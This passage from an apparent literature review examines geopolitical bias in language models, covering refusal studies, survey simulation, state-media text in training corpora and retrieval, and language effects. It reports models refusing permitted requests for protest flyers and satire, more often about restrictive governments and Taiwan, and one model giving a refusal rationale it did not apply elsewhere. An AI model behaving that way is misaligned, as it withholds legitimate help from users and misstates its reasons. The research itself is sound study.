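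One of those tests is less convincing. Choi and colleagues took resolutions that had passed, pretended that a veto had blocked them, and asked the models who had cast it. The models mostly blamed Russia. The researchers count this as bias because nobody had vetoed these resolutions, but Russia has used its veto more often than any other member, so a well-informed person who knew nothing else about the resolutions would probably guess the same.

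### Refusing to criticise repressive governments

Even if models rate repressive governments poorly, they do not criticise them freely, according to a study by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models from six companies in March 2026. It covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States).

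The models gave 13,524 usable responses to seven questions, each repeated five times for each of four leaders or institutions per place. Two of the questions were requests for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests about the freer places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The questions were in English and were sent from an internet address in Australia, where such material is legal.

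The average hides large differences between models. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about the freer places and 30% of those about the restrictive ones, while GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%. Grok 4 Fast refused none at all. Some of the published figures conflict. The report's text gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of zero, but one of its tables shows the model refusing a quarter of the requests about Taiwan.

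Taiwan is also a reason to doubt that speech laws explain all the refusals. It is free, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four free places. Models may be reacting to any subject that seems politically sensitive, whether or not criticism is illegal in the place concerned.

Three other questions asked for a yes-or-no opinion. The models declined to answer 41% of these for both groups of places. When they answered, they were significantly more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. These answers may not show approval, since 57% of them cited risk, compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about freer places.

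The refusals are consistent with the low ratings, because a rating measures how a model assesses a government, while a refusal measures whether it will help someone attack that government. A model that associates Saudi Arabia with repression may both rate its government badly and treat a protest flyer as dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a favourable opinion in only 3% of its 31 answers about China's authorities. It also refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, but wrote all five about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

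Tests that use only one of these measures can therefore mislead. A study that used only forced labels, or counted only the flyers models wrote, would leave out refusals, so it wouldn't show that users may get less criticism of a repressive ruler than of an elected one.

DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, gave favourable answers to all 60 opinion questions about China, so caution about the user's safety can't be the whole explanation. The other models did not consistently favour Western allies. Grok 4 Fast was favourable in only 2% of its answers about Chile and 3% of those about the United States. GPT-5 mini was favourable to Taiwan in 56% of its answers and to Chile in 3%, although both are democracies. GPT-5 mini is newer than GPT-4o mini and its opinions are still uneven, which is weak evidence against the second half of OpenAI's reply. The samples are small, and these questions also required a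 yes or no.

### From answers to causes

Direct questions are good evidence of how a model behaves under the conditions tested. If a model refuses to write a flyer about one king but will write it about another, the refusal affects the user whatever the reason. But the result applies to a product only if the test uses that product's settings. The Oversight Board supplied its own general instructions and switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters, and Kerche and colleagues used GPT-4o mini through an API instead of the ChatGPT app.

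The answers are much weaker evidence of where a preference came from, since either pretraining or post-training could have produced the Silicon Gaze rankings. Kerche and colleagues call the bias an intrinsic feature of generative AI, but their evidence comes almost entirely from one finished model. In the later test, three of the five models leaned the other way on matters of taste. Those three may have learned from different text, or post-training may have corrected or reversed an earlier bias. Models from several companies show the effect of context, so Trhlik and colleagues suspect it comes from pretraining, but shared post-training practices could also explain it, as with the name-swap results.

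Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much. In one refusal to make a flyer about Turkey's president, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited a rule that covered any political figure in any country, but it made flyers about Trump and King Charles. The Oversight Board treats such explanations as unreliable and doesn't attribute its results to any one stage of training. Separating the effects of each stage requires giving a base model and its post-trained version the same forced choices.

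## Checking model answers against measured facts

A model's choice between two countries shows a preference, but not whether it is accurate. To check accuracy, researchers compare the model's answers with measurements such as infant mortality rates or survey results. A mismatch may mean that the model learned a false reputation, lacks information about the country, or misinterpreted the question. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, models did worst on African and Asian topics, so some of their errors about poor countries probably come from gaps in knowledge.

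### Rating places with and without a right answer

In an early study, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked five models to rate about 2,000 populated places from 0.0 to 9.9 on one topic at a time. Some topics had measured answers and others did not. They described each place by its coordinates, address and surroundings.

Six topics had measured answers, including infant mortality, population density and rainfall. GPT-4 Turbo put places in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.83 between its ratings and the measurements, where 1 means an identical order. Five other topics had no accepted measurement: how likable, attractive, moral, intelligent and hard-working residents were on average. On these, the models tended to give their lowest ratings to Africa, parts of the Middle East and South Asia, and their highest to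 North America, Europe, Australia and parts of East Asia. The models did not agree in this way on control topics that barely vary by place, such as residents' body temperature.

To measure the bias, the researchers compared the ratings on these five topics with infant survival, which they used as a proxy for living conditions:

B = ρ × MAD × a²,

where ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answered. For morality, Gemini Pro had a correlation of 0.63, an average distance of 1.23 and an answer rate of 1, so its score was about 0.77, the highest in the study. Mixtral would have scored 0.42 for intelligence, but it answered only 67% of the questions, which cut its score to 0.19.

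A model can score low and still consistently favor some places over others. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.01 for morality because its ratings hardly varied. When the researchers used the probabilities behind its answers instead of its single most likely rating, the correlation between its ratings and infant survival rose from 0.10 to 0.55, although the differences between places were still tiny.

The state and country names seem to matter more than the rest of the address. The correlation for GPT-3.5's likability ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.34 without any address, then rose to 0.48 with only the state and country restored.

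The formula treats any link between morality ratings and infant survival as bias. This is a value judgement, though most people would probably accept it. Infant survival also varies with region, so the score can't distinguish bias against poverty from bias against Africa.

On measured topics, the models underestimated infant mortality in South and South-East Asia and overestimated how built-up poorer regions were. A general tendency to rate poor places too negatively would have produced the opposite errors. The bias against poor places was clearer on topics where the models had no measurements to learn from, which fits the idea that they learned those places' reputations.

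### Answering the European Social Survey

Silicon sampling is the use of a language model in place of survey respondents. Wang tested it against the European Social Survey, which asks people in 30 countries about subjects such as trust, immigration and health. Wang took 685 respondents from each country and described each one briefly in English. The full description used 20 details, including country, age, education, income and political leaning. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then answered 42 survey questions as each person, giving only a number for each answer.

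For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers by country and calculated the correlation between these 30 averages and the real ones. The table shows Qwen's median correlation across the questions.

| Details in the description | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender and age | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Gender, age and country | 0.52 |
| All 20 details | 0.44 |
| All except country and region | 0.34 |

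The country's name alone did better than the full description. Adding either political details or details about education, work and income to the short description made the ranking of countries worse.

The personal details barely helped the models predict individuals either. Within a country, the typical correlation between simulated and real answers was below 0.03, while a simple statistical model using five personal details reached 0.21. Qwen therefore seems to have used much the same country-level prior for everyone, rather than working out a country's average from the people who live there.

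Wang also gave respondents the wrong country and left their other details unchanged. On the 29 questions whose scales ran in the expected direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real country was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The answers given under a wrong name didn't match the named country well either, since comparing them with that country instead raised the correlation by only about 0.01. The remaining details still gave clues to the real country. A separate classifier identified it from descriptions without a country name 29% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing.

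Even with the right name, Qwen did no better than some simple methods. Averaging the real survey results of a country's neighbours gave a median correlation of 0.55, and came closer to the country's actual answers than Qwen did on 41 of the 42 questions. A prediction from region and GDP per head reached 0.62. A model using only rough information about a country's region and wealth might therefore do as well as Qwen, though Wang didn't test whether Qwen relied on such information.

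### Why some rankings came out backwards

Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The worst correlation was −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish.

Most of the backwards rankings came from the answer scale. A correlation of −0.82 is hard to explain unless the model had some consistent information about the countries, because a model with none would produce correlations scattered around zero. If the model had interpreted the question correctly, that information would have to be badly wrong, and a false reputation would be a likely cause.

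On the question about gay men and lesbians, 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement. The survey's respondents saw a card explaining this, but the models received only the range of numbers. Suppose the real averages are 1.5 in a tolerant country and 3.5 in a less tolerant one. A model that estimates attitudes in both countries correctly but treats 5 as strong agreement would answer 4.5 and 2.5, reversing the ranking.

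Ten of the 11 backwards rankings were on questions with reversed scales like this one. When Wang repeated 22 of the questions with the ends of each scale described in words, Qwen's median correlation rose from about 0.32 to 0.65. The country's name had made the rankings worse on most reversed questions, but with the descriptions it improved 8 of the 10 in the main comparison. Llama showed a similar change. Any test of country bias that uses unlabelled numbers could therefore record praise as criticism.

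Fixing the scale doesn't show whether the model's answers about a country come from facts or reputation, and neither do the study's other experiments. Wang suggests that models reproduce what people say publicly about a country instead of what its residents report. In support, Wang notes that Qwen did well on trust in institutions, which is widely written about, and badly on several questions about income, health and safety. But those questions also had reversed scales, which could explain the difference.

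A better test would use traits on which reputation and measurement disagree, such as those in the national character study by Terracciano and colleagues. A model's answers could then closely match only one of the two.

### Errors in both directions

Models' errors in predicting life satisfaction don't consistently favour rich countries over poor ones, as they would if the models simply rated rich countries more favourably. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from their personal details and country of residence. After adjusting for details such as income and health, country differences in people's real answers ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points relative to the United States, while those in the models' predictions were mostly between −0.5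 and +0.5.

The models underestimated satisfaction in some poorer countries and overestimated it in others. They missed the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and they rated Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only slightly below average, although people there had reported very low satisfaction.

Predictions were generally less accurate for poorer countries. One reason may be that the models predicted about the same effect from extra income everywhere, although it raised satisfaction more in less developed countries. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) also found that nine models predicted survey answers better for richer countries. The differences were modest, with a standard deviation between countries of about 3–5% of average accuracy. Lower accuracy for a country is unfair to people who rely on the predictions,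 but it doesn't mean the models rated that country more negatively.

Language models' ratings of press freedom are evidence against a simple preference for the West. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings of 180 countries with the World Press Freedom Index, which draws on expert assessments. Each model rated between 71% and 97% of the countries below their index scores, and the models tended to underrate freer countries the most. The paper suggests that this may be because journalists in free countries can report attacks on the press, while censorship elsewhere keeps such reports out of the training text.

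A simpler explanation is that the models' scores were noisy or too close together. Either problem would make the freest countries look worse than they are relative to the least free. The index may also partly reflect countries' reputations, as the corruption indices did for Latvia and Ukraine. Five of the six models rated their developer's home country more favourably than their other ratings would predict. DeepSeek scored China nearly 20 points above the index on a 100-point scale.

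A country's wealth also doesn't seem to predict how readily models mention it when it is given as the user's location. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models a user's country along with unrelated requests. Asked for a metaphor about time for a user in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B wrote about the tide in Kiribati. Llama 3.1 8B named the country in 31.7% of its answers when the location was in both the general instructions and the user's profile, compared with 0.04% when it had no location.

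Across countries, the average rate of such mentions had almost no correlation with GDP per head (0.05) or internet use (−0.06). It had a weak negative correlation with enrolment in higher education (−0.17), accounting for about 3% of the variation. The software counted any word of more than three letters from a country's name, so "islands" alone would count as a mention of the Solomon Islands. That may have inflated the rates for Oceania, which were the highest of any region. The study didn't check whether the mentions were flattering.

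### Limits of the yardstick

Surveys cover some countries much better than others. The European Social Survey leaves out Africa and Latin America. Jian and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which has much wider coverage, but only 161 of its 257 multiple-choice questions were available in all 59 of their countries. They dropped the section on corruption because only one shared question remained. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that good national surveys are expensive and sometimes don't exist in poorer countries. The countries with the least training text may therefore also have the least survey data to check a model against. In repressive countries, people may hide their opinions from interviewers, and a model that correctly guessed their real opinions would then look wrong.

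A model's measured agreement with a survey also depends on how researchers calculate it. Wang's median correlation for Qwen with all 20 details was 0.44, but pooling all countries and questions into one calculation gave 0.82. The pooled figure is high largely because some questions use a scale from 1 to 4 and others from 0 to 10, so a model that gives bigger numbers on the longer scales will score well even if it ranks the countries badly.

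Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four models' answers with those of people in six countries. The measure was the average squared difference between answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Britain and the United States differed by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. The model Mistral differed from Americans by 0.022 when it reasoned before answering and Libovický averaged many random samples, but by 0.188 when Libovický used its single most likely response instead. Depending on the method, the same model could therefore look about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, or further from them than Iranians are.

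Some judgements have no measured counterpart at all. Choi and colleagues asked models which permanent members of the UN Security Council were more "uncooperative", and built a substitute standard from the countries' votes on failed resolutions. If s is the share of relevant resolutions that a country helped to write, then leaving aside a small minimum value,

vote in favour = 0.5 × (1 − s)

vote against = −1 × s.

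The researchers reason that supporting one's own proposals is partly self-interest. But a country that writes 40% of the resolutions gains 0.3 for each vote in favour and loses 0.4 for each vote against, while one that writes none gains 0.5 and loses almost nothing, even if it vetoes often. Under this standard, China came first or tied for first on five of the eight Council functions, and all four models appeared biased against China on six of the eight. In the voting test, which used China's real votes as the standard, three of the four models overstated its support for resolutions.

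## State-controlled media and the language of the question

Most of the tests so far have used English questions. Someone in Beijing or Belgrade will probably ask in Chinese or Serbian, and the model's answer may then draw more on text in that language. If the government there controls the press, much of that text may portray the government favorably.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that such control already affects ordinary commercial models, probably without anyone planning it. They ran six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries. They accept that each study's results could have other explanations, and base their argument on how well the six fit together.

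### Scripted news in a training corpus

The researchers began with two collections of news they could trace to the Chinese state, and they call both "state-coordinated media". The first has about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government. Both party and commercial newspapers printed these articles. The second has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches its users Xi Jinping Thought.

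They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, which has 189 million documents in Chinese. They split every document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared documents by cosine similarity. If each sequence occurs only once in a document, this is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B).

A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two documents with 500 sequences each would need to share 100 of them. A web page with 10,000 sequences would only just match if it contained all of a 400-sequence article. Two assistants read a sample of pairs with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

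About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

According to Waight and colleagues, this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio is inflated because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the team searched for copies of Wikipedia's text the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

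Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. Most overlapped with parts of an official article, not all of it, partly because official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked government websites would therefore miss most of this text. Shared wording doesn't always mean approval, since a critic who quotes a party statement at length could also produce a match.

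Companies keep the training text of commercial models secret, so the second study tested what those models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of state-coordinated media. They gave the first ten words of each to five GPT and Claude models and compared the continuations with the real ones. They counted a continuation as memorised if the number of character edits needed to correct it was less than 40% of its length.

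The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a share as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. However, some of the phrases are slogans that a model could have picked up almost anywhere, such as a formula about following Xi Jinping Thought and strengthening the "Four Consciousnesses". The team also got models to reproduce some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripted articles, which is better evidence that the articles themselves were in the training text.

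### Training a model on scripted news

The third study comes closest to training otherwise identical models on different text, the experiment that corpus counts can't replace. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted newspaper articles
- other articles from the same pool of newspapers, with similar topics, dates and lengths
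- CulturaX pages of similar length that had little or no overlap with state-coordinated media.

The researchers trained each version of the model on up to 64,000 documents and saved a copy after every 6,400. They gave every copy the same brief instruction tuning, mostly in English, then asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 model that had received only the instruction tuning.

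After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time. Those articles contain at most 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount by pretraining standards. The other two sets also made the model more favourable, but less so than the scripted articles. Part of the effect therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the government's scripts seem to add to it.

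One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on ordinary newspaper articles answered that it is not and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted articles described China as a democracy. The contrast is not always this clear. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the version trained on web pages answered that they are and described the electoral system as multi-party.

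The scripted articles also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and weaker in English. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B. Translating the instruction-tuning examples into Chinese reduced the effect.

This experiment is good evidence that text can change how a model judges a country, which name-swap tests and surveys can't establish, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in commercial models. Llama was trained on the articles at the very end of its pretraining, and the last text in training tends to influence a model most. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The researchers also matched the newspaper articles only by broad topic, so the scripted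 ones may contain more about the Communist Party and its leaders than the others do.

The 80% figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so very slight changes in four out of five answers could produce it. To address this, the team had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own as reflecting positively on China or not. Scripted articles again raised the share of positive answers the most.

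### The same question in Chinese and in English

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media, their answers about China should be more favourable when the question is in Chinese. For the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages in November 2023. They translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare each pair in a single language, without knowing which answer came from the Chinese-language question. The assistants judged that answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, for questions about other countries.

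A larger version of the test used language models as judges:

| Model | Answers about China that were more favourable in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The more capable model from each company had the wider gap. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

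In the fifth study, the team replaced its own questions with 952 that real people had written in Chinese about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and got the same result. Most of these questions came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics, and in nearly half of those they sampled, the user wanted help writing a text such as a school essay.

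The gap between languages could have causes other than state-coordinated media. Chinese writers may speak well of their country because they like it or because they censor themselves, without officials scripting what they write. Companies may also post-train their models differently in the two languages. A more favourable answer isn't necessarily less accurate, since English text about China could be harsher than the facts justify.

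Who develops the model may matter more than the language of the question. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the last study, the team chose countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language, so that one country's media probably supplies much of the text in that language. These include Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Iceland, but not China or Russia. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and had a model judge which answer was more favorable to the country.

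Where the press is less free, a country was more likely to get favorable answers in its national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favorable, or those in the national language were slightly less so. The pattern mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English in the comparison. It didn't appear when the questions were about the United States and China, so the models don't simply give more favorable answers in languages such as Turkmen.

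This is still a correlation between countries, and countries with controlled media differ from the others in many ways, including wealth and how much their people write online. The team measured press freedom with the World Press Freedom Index, whose scores may partly reflect a country's reputation.

If the media are the cause, the pattern may arise because controlled newspapers fill the training text with praise, or because free newspapers fill it with criticism of their own governments. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between news outlets encourages negative coverage. The distinction matters for curation because an editor can delete praise from a corpus but can't restore criticism that censorship stopped people from writing.

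The models in these tests date from 2023 to early 2025. The researchers report that they have since replicated the memorisation test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country study on the newest models available when the paper came out. They present the replications on a project page.

### How much of the web is state media

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of consistently phrased text in a language that has little other text and is spoken mostly in one country. Li and colleagues' WorldStateMedia dataset shows which languages fit that description. It contains 118 million articles from 136 countries, found in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, or 58 million without repeat copies from different crawls.

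"State media" here includes any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, so it covers the BBC as well as Russia's RT. The researchers used the State Media Monitor database to separate editorially independent outlets from those whose editorial line the state controls. Some outlets have no label, so the controlled and independent shares don't always add up to 100%.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Share of those from controlled outlets |
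|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share of state media pages in a language doesn't always mean that the local government supplied many of them. Nigeria has many of the world's Hausa speakers, but its state media supplied only 323 pages in languages other than English. Foreign public broadcasters with Hausa services probably wrote most of the Hausa pages.

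Li and colleagues' figure for Chinese is much lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but Li's team counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight's team counted official wording wherever it appeared. If only 12% of Waight's matching pages were on known government or news sites, the matching pages on those sites make up about 0.2% of Chinese pages. The close agreement with Li's figure is partly luck, because the corpora and lists of sites differ, but it shows how much official wording a count of websites can miss.

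In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This sounds as if controlled media had flooded the English web, but state media of both kinds made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the figures gives a clearer picture:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

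Controlled outlets' share barely grew over the whole period, while independent outlets nearly disappeared. Li and colleagues identify turning points in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and in 2024, when the number from independent outlets fell several-fold. They attribute the 2024 drop to publishers blocking the crawlers that collect pages for corpora. Publishers who block crawlers to protect their work may therefore be giving more influence over corpora to governments that want their material copied.

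The labels exaggerate the trend somewhat. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 label to every year, and State Media Monitor had just reclassified the American agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Europe from independent to controlled. With labels from 2022, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. "Controlled" also doesn't mean hostile to the West. The United States has more English pages in the dataset than any other country, and 58% of those pages count as controlled.

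Even at less than 1% of all pages, state-controlled media could still supply much of the text on a particular subject, because most of the web isn't news. For a case study of Russian and Ukrainian media, the researchers collected about 216,000 distinct English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets and 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. They used language models to extract factual statements from the articles and grouped the statements into 1,476 topics, of which more than 1,100 contained only Russian statements. In one typical contrast, a Russian outlet said Crimea had "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one said Russia had annexed it. The gap was much smaller in the countries' own languages, with 31,000 Russian articles and 18,000 Ukrainian ones. Private newspapers, which the dataset leaves out, probably wrote far more about Crimea in English than either government did.

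### When a model looks up state media

Many chatbots search for documents and read them before replying, a process called retrieval, so state media can also affect an answer without being in the training text. Li and colleagues tested retrieval by asking four models from 2024 which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. They used 720 questions, written in English and in the languages of the countries claiming each territory.

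The researchers varied what the models could read. In some runs, a question in Russian brought up only Russian state media, and in others it brought up the state media of every country with a claim. They also compared outlets' English pages, which are mainly for foreigners, with their pages in other languages. To measure bias, they treated Wikipedia's answer as correct and calculated

bias = (a − b) / b,

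where a is how often the model is right in the language of the country that controls the territory, and b is how often it is right in the other claimants' languages. If the model is right 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, the bias is 100%.

For Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, the bias exceeded 100% when each question retrieved English pages from a single country's outlets. Pages from the same countries in their own languages had less effect. Governments may make stronger claims to foreigners than to their own citizens, or the models may give more weight to English, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Mixing pages from the different claimants' media made answers more consistent across languages.

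Text from state media made the models' English answers less accurate in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source, and more accurate in 2. Text from Wikipedia improved them in 7 of 8, but this was almost guaranteed because Wikipedia also supplied the answers counted as correct. Agreement with Wikipedia is a reasonable guide to who controls a territory, but a less reliable guide to who should control it.

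### American answers in other languages

Asking in another language doesn't always move a model away from an American point of view. In *Location Not Found* (2026), Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. They asked in twelve languages without naming a country. Their measure of bias is

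bias = share of replies that include the American answer − share expected by coincidence.

Countries sometimes share an answer, so the bias score subtracts the share of replies that would match the American answer by coincidence. In the eleven languages other than English, 50% of replies included the American answer, and coincidence would account for 26%, so the average bias was 0.24. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date for the American constitution.

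In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer but added the American one, such as listing the American dialling code beside the Korean one. In 6.5%, it gave only the American answer. In another 8.7%, the language belonged to several countries, and the model chose an answer that was correct for some of them and also for the United States.

The models also treated countries that share a language unequally. Replies in Spanish gave answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than their number would predict, and for Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua less often. Population explained part of this. Across all the languages, the logarithm of a country's number of speakers accounted for 41% of the variation in how often its answers appeared. A country with ten times as many speakers as another scored about 0.19 higher, on a scale where 1 means a country's fair share.

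Naming the country in the question helped, but the errors that remained in the more accurate models were more likely to be American answers. These results show that asking a question in Korean or French is only a weak cue for a model to answer about Korea or France. They don't measure approval, since a wrong dialling code expresses no opinion of a country, but a user who asks about "the government" or "the courts" might get a judgement about a country they didn't have in mind.

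### When sources in different languages disagree

Models given several documents may also favour some languages over others. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory sentences in a collection of news articles. One sentence might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, while the other, in a different language, named John Ashwren. The researchers asked twelve models for the singer's name, then swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again. A model that both times chose the singer named in the English sentence was favouring English.

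The models hardly ever mentioned the contradiction. When given 25,000 words to read, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in 2,385 of 2,400 replies. The instruction to answer "with only the full name" encouraged this, but the models still didn't mention most contradictions in the tests without that instruction.

Models chose sentences in Russian less often than those in English, German, Chinese and Turkish. When the choice between English and Russian depended on language, the researchers estimate that the models were 7 to 38 times as likely to choose English as Russian in the longest collections. Models from both China and the West showed this bias. Poor reading of Russian doesn't explain it, because the models could find the answer when all the text was in Russian. Many models also preferred sentences in the language of the question, and GPT-5 nano chose the Russian sentence almost only when the question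 was in Russian.

Language seems to matter more than Östling and Kurfalı suggest. They estimate that other factors decided at least 90% of cases, but they appear to have divided the count for one pair of languages by the total for all ten pairs. Each pair has 120 comparisons, 24 in each of five question languages. For English and Russian, the most extreme pair, language decided 97 of GPT-5 mini's 120 comparisons, 93 of them in favor of English.

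The cause is unknown. The models may have learned to treat Russian-language sources as less reliable, but nobody has tested this, and the contradictions were about invented singers and company directors, not politics. A model that summarises news from several countries could leave out a Russian source's version of events even when it is true. Asking in Russian would make that less likely, though it could also lead the model to include more state media claims.

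### Why China and Russia scored lower in their own languages

The Chinese results seem to contradict the name-swap test by Elbouanani and colleagues, in which China and Russia received lower scores in their own languages than in English. The conflict is about China, because Waight and colleagues didn't compare commercial models' answers in Russian with those in English, and Russia isn't one of their 37 countries. Differences between the two studies could explain the conflict.

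The two studies used different scales. Waight's team compared two answers about China directly, while Elbouanani and colleagues measured how many standard deviations China was from the average of 228 countries in the same language. Suppose that in English a model gives China a 50% chance of being credible and the average country 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. China's score is −1. If the model gives China 60% and the average country 75% in Chinese, with the same standard deviation, China's score is −1.5, even though its chance of being credible is 10 points higher than in English. Both findings could therefore be true of the same model.

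The tasks also differ. To answer an open question about the National People's Congress, a model has to supply the content itself, and much of the available Chinese text on that subject repeats official wording. In the name-swap test, the model only picks a label for a passage it is given. The passages concern events such as blocked aid and name China but not its leaders or institutions, so official Chinese phrases have less chance to influence the result.

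Translation is a less convincing explanation. Elbouanani and colleagues used software to translate English sentences written in the style of Western journalism, and the Chinese versions might resemble foreign news more than a party newspaper. But Waight's team found the same gap whether it used its own plain questions or ones written by Chinese users, so native phrasing doesn't seem necessary to produce the gap.

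Nine of the sixteen models in the name-swap test come from the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes the conflict harder to explain, because those models should, if anything, be more favorable to China in Chinese. However, all sixteen are fairly small, and Waight and colleagues found wider gaps between languages in the more capable commercial models.

Studies by Salnikov and colleagues on accounts of history and by Tumurchuluun and colleagues on stereotypes also suggest that the same model's output can reflect different attitudes in different languages. Neither study shows which language produces the fairer judgement of China.

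The difference in scale is the easiest explanation to check, because Elbouanani and colleagues must already have the unstandardised probabilities. If China's raw scores are higher in Chinese than in English, there is no contradiction. If they are lower, the next step would be to give the same models both tasks, using passages by Chinese writers as well as translated ones.

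## Whether the bias enters in pretraining or in post-training

Editing a pretraining corpus can reduce a model's bias only if the model learned the bias from that corpus. Elbouanani and colleagues propose curation because they think training data is a large part of the cause. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that geopolitical bias comes from post-training instead. If they are right, a developer could spend heavily on cleaning web text and still release a geopolitically biased model, because the example answers and ratings used in post-training would introduce the bias.

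### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent tested seven families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three come from Western companies (Mistral from France, and Meta's LLaMA 3 and Google's Gemma 4 from the United States) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 and Zhipu's GLM 4). In each family, they compared the base model with its post-trained version. Both versions have the same pretraining, so a difference in their answers should come from post-training.

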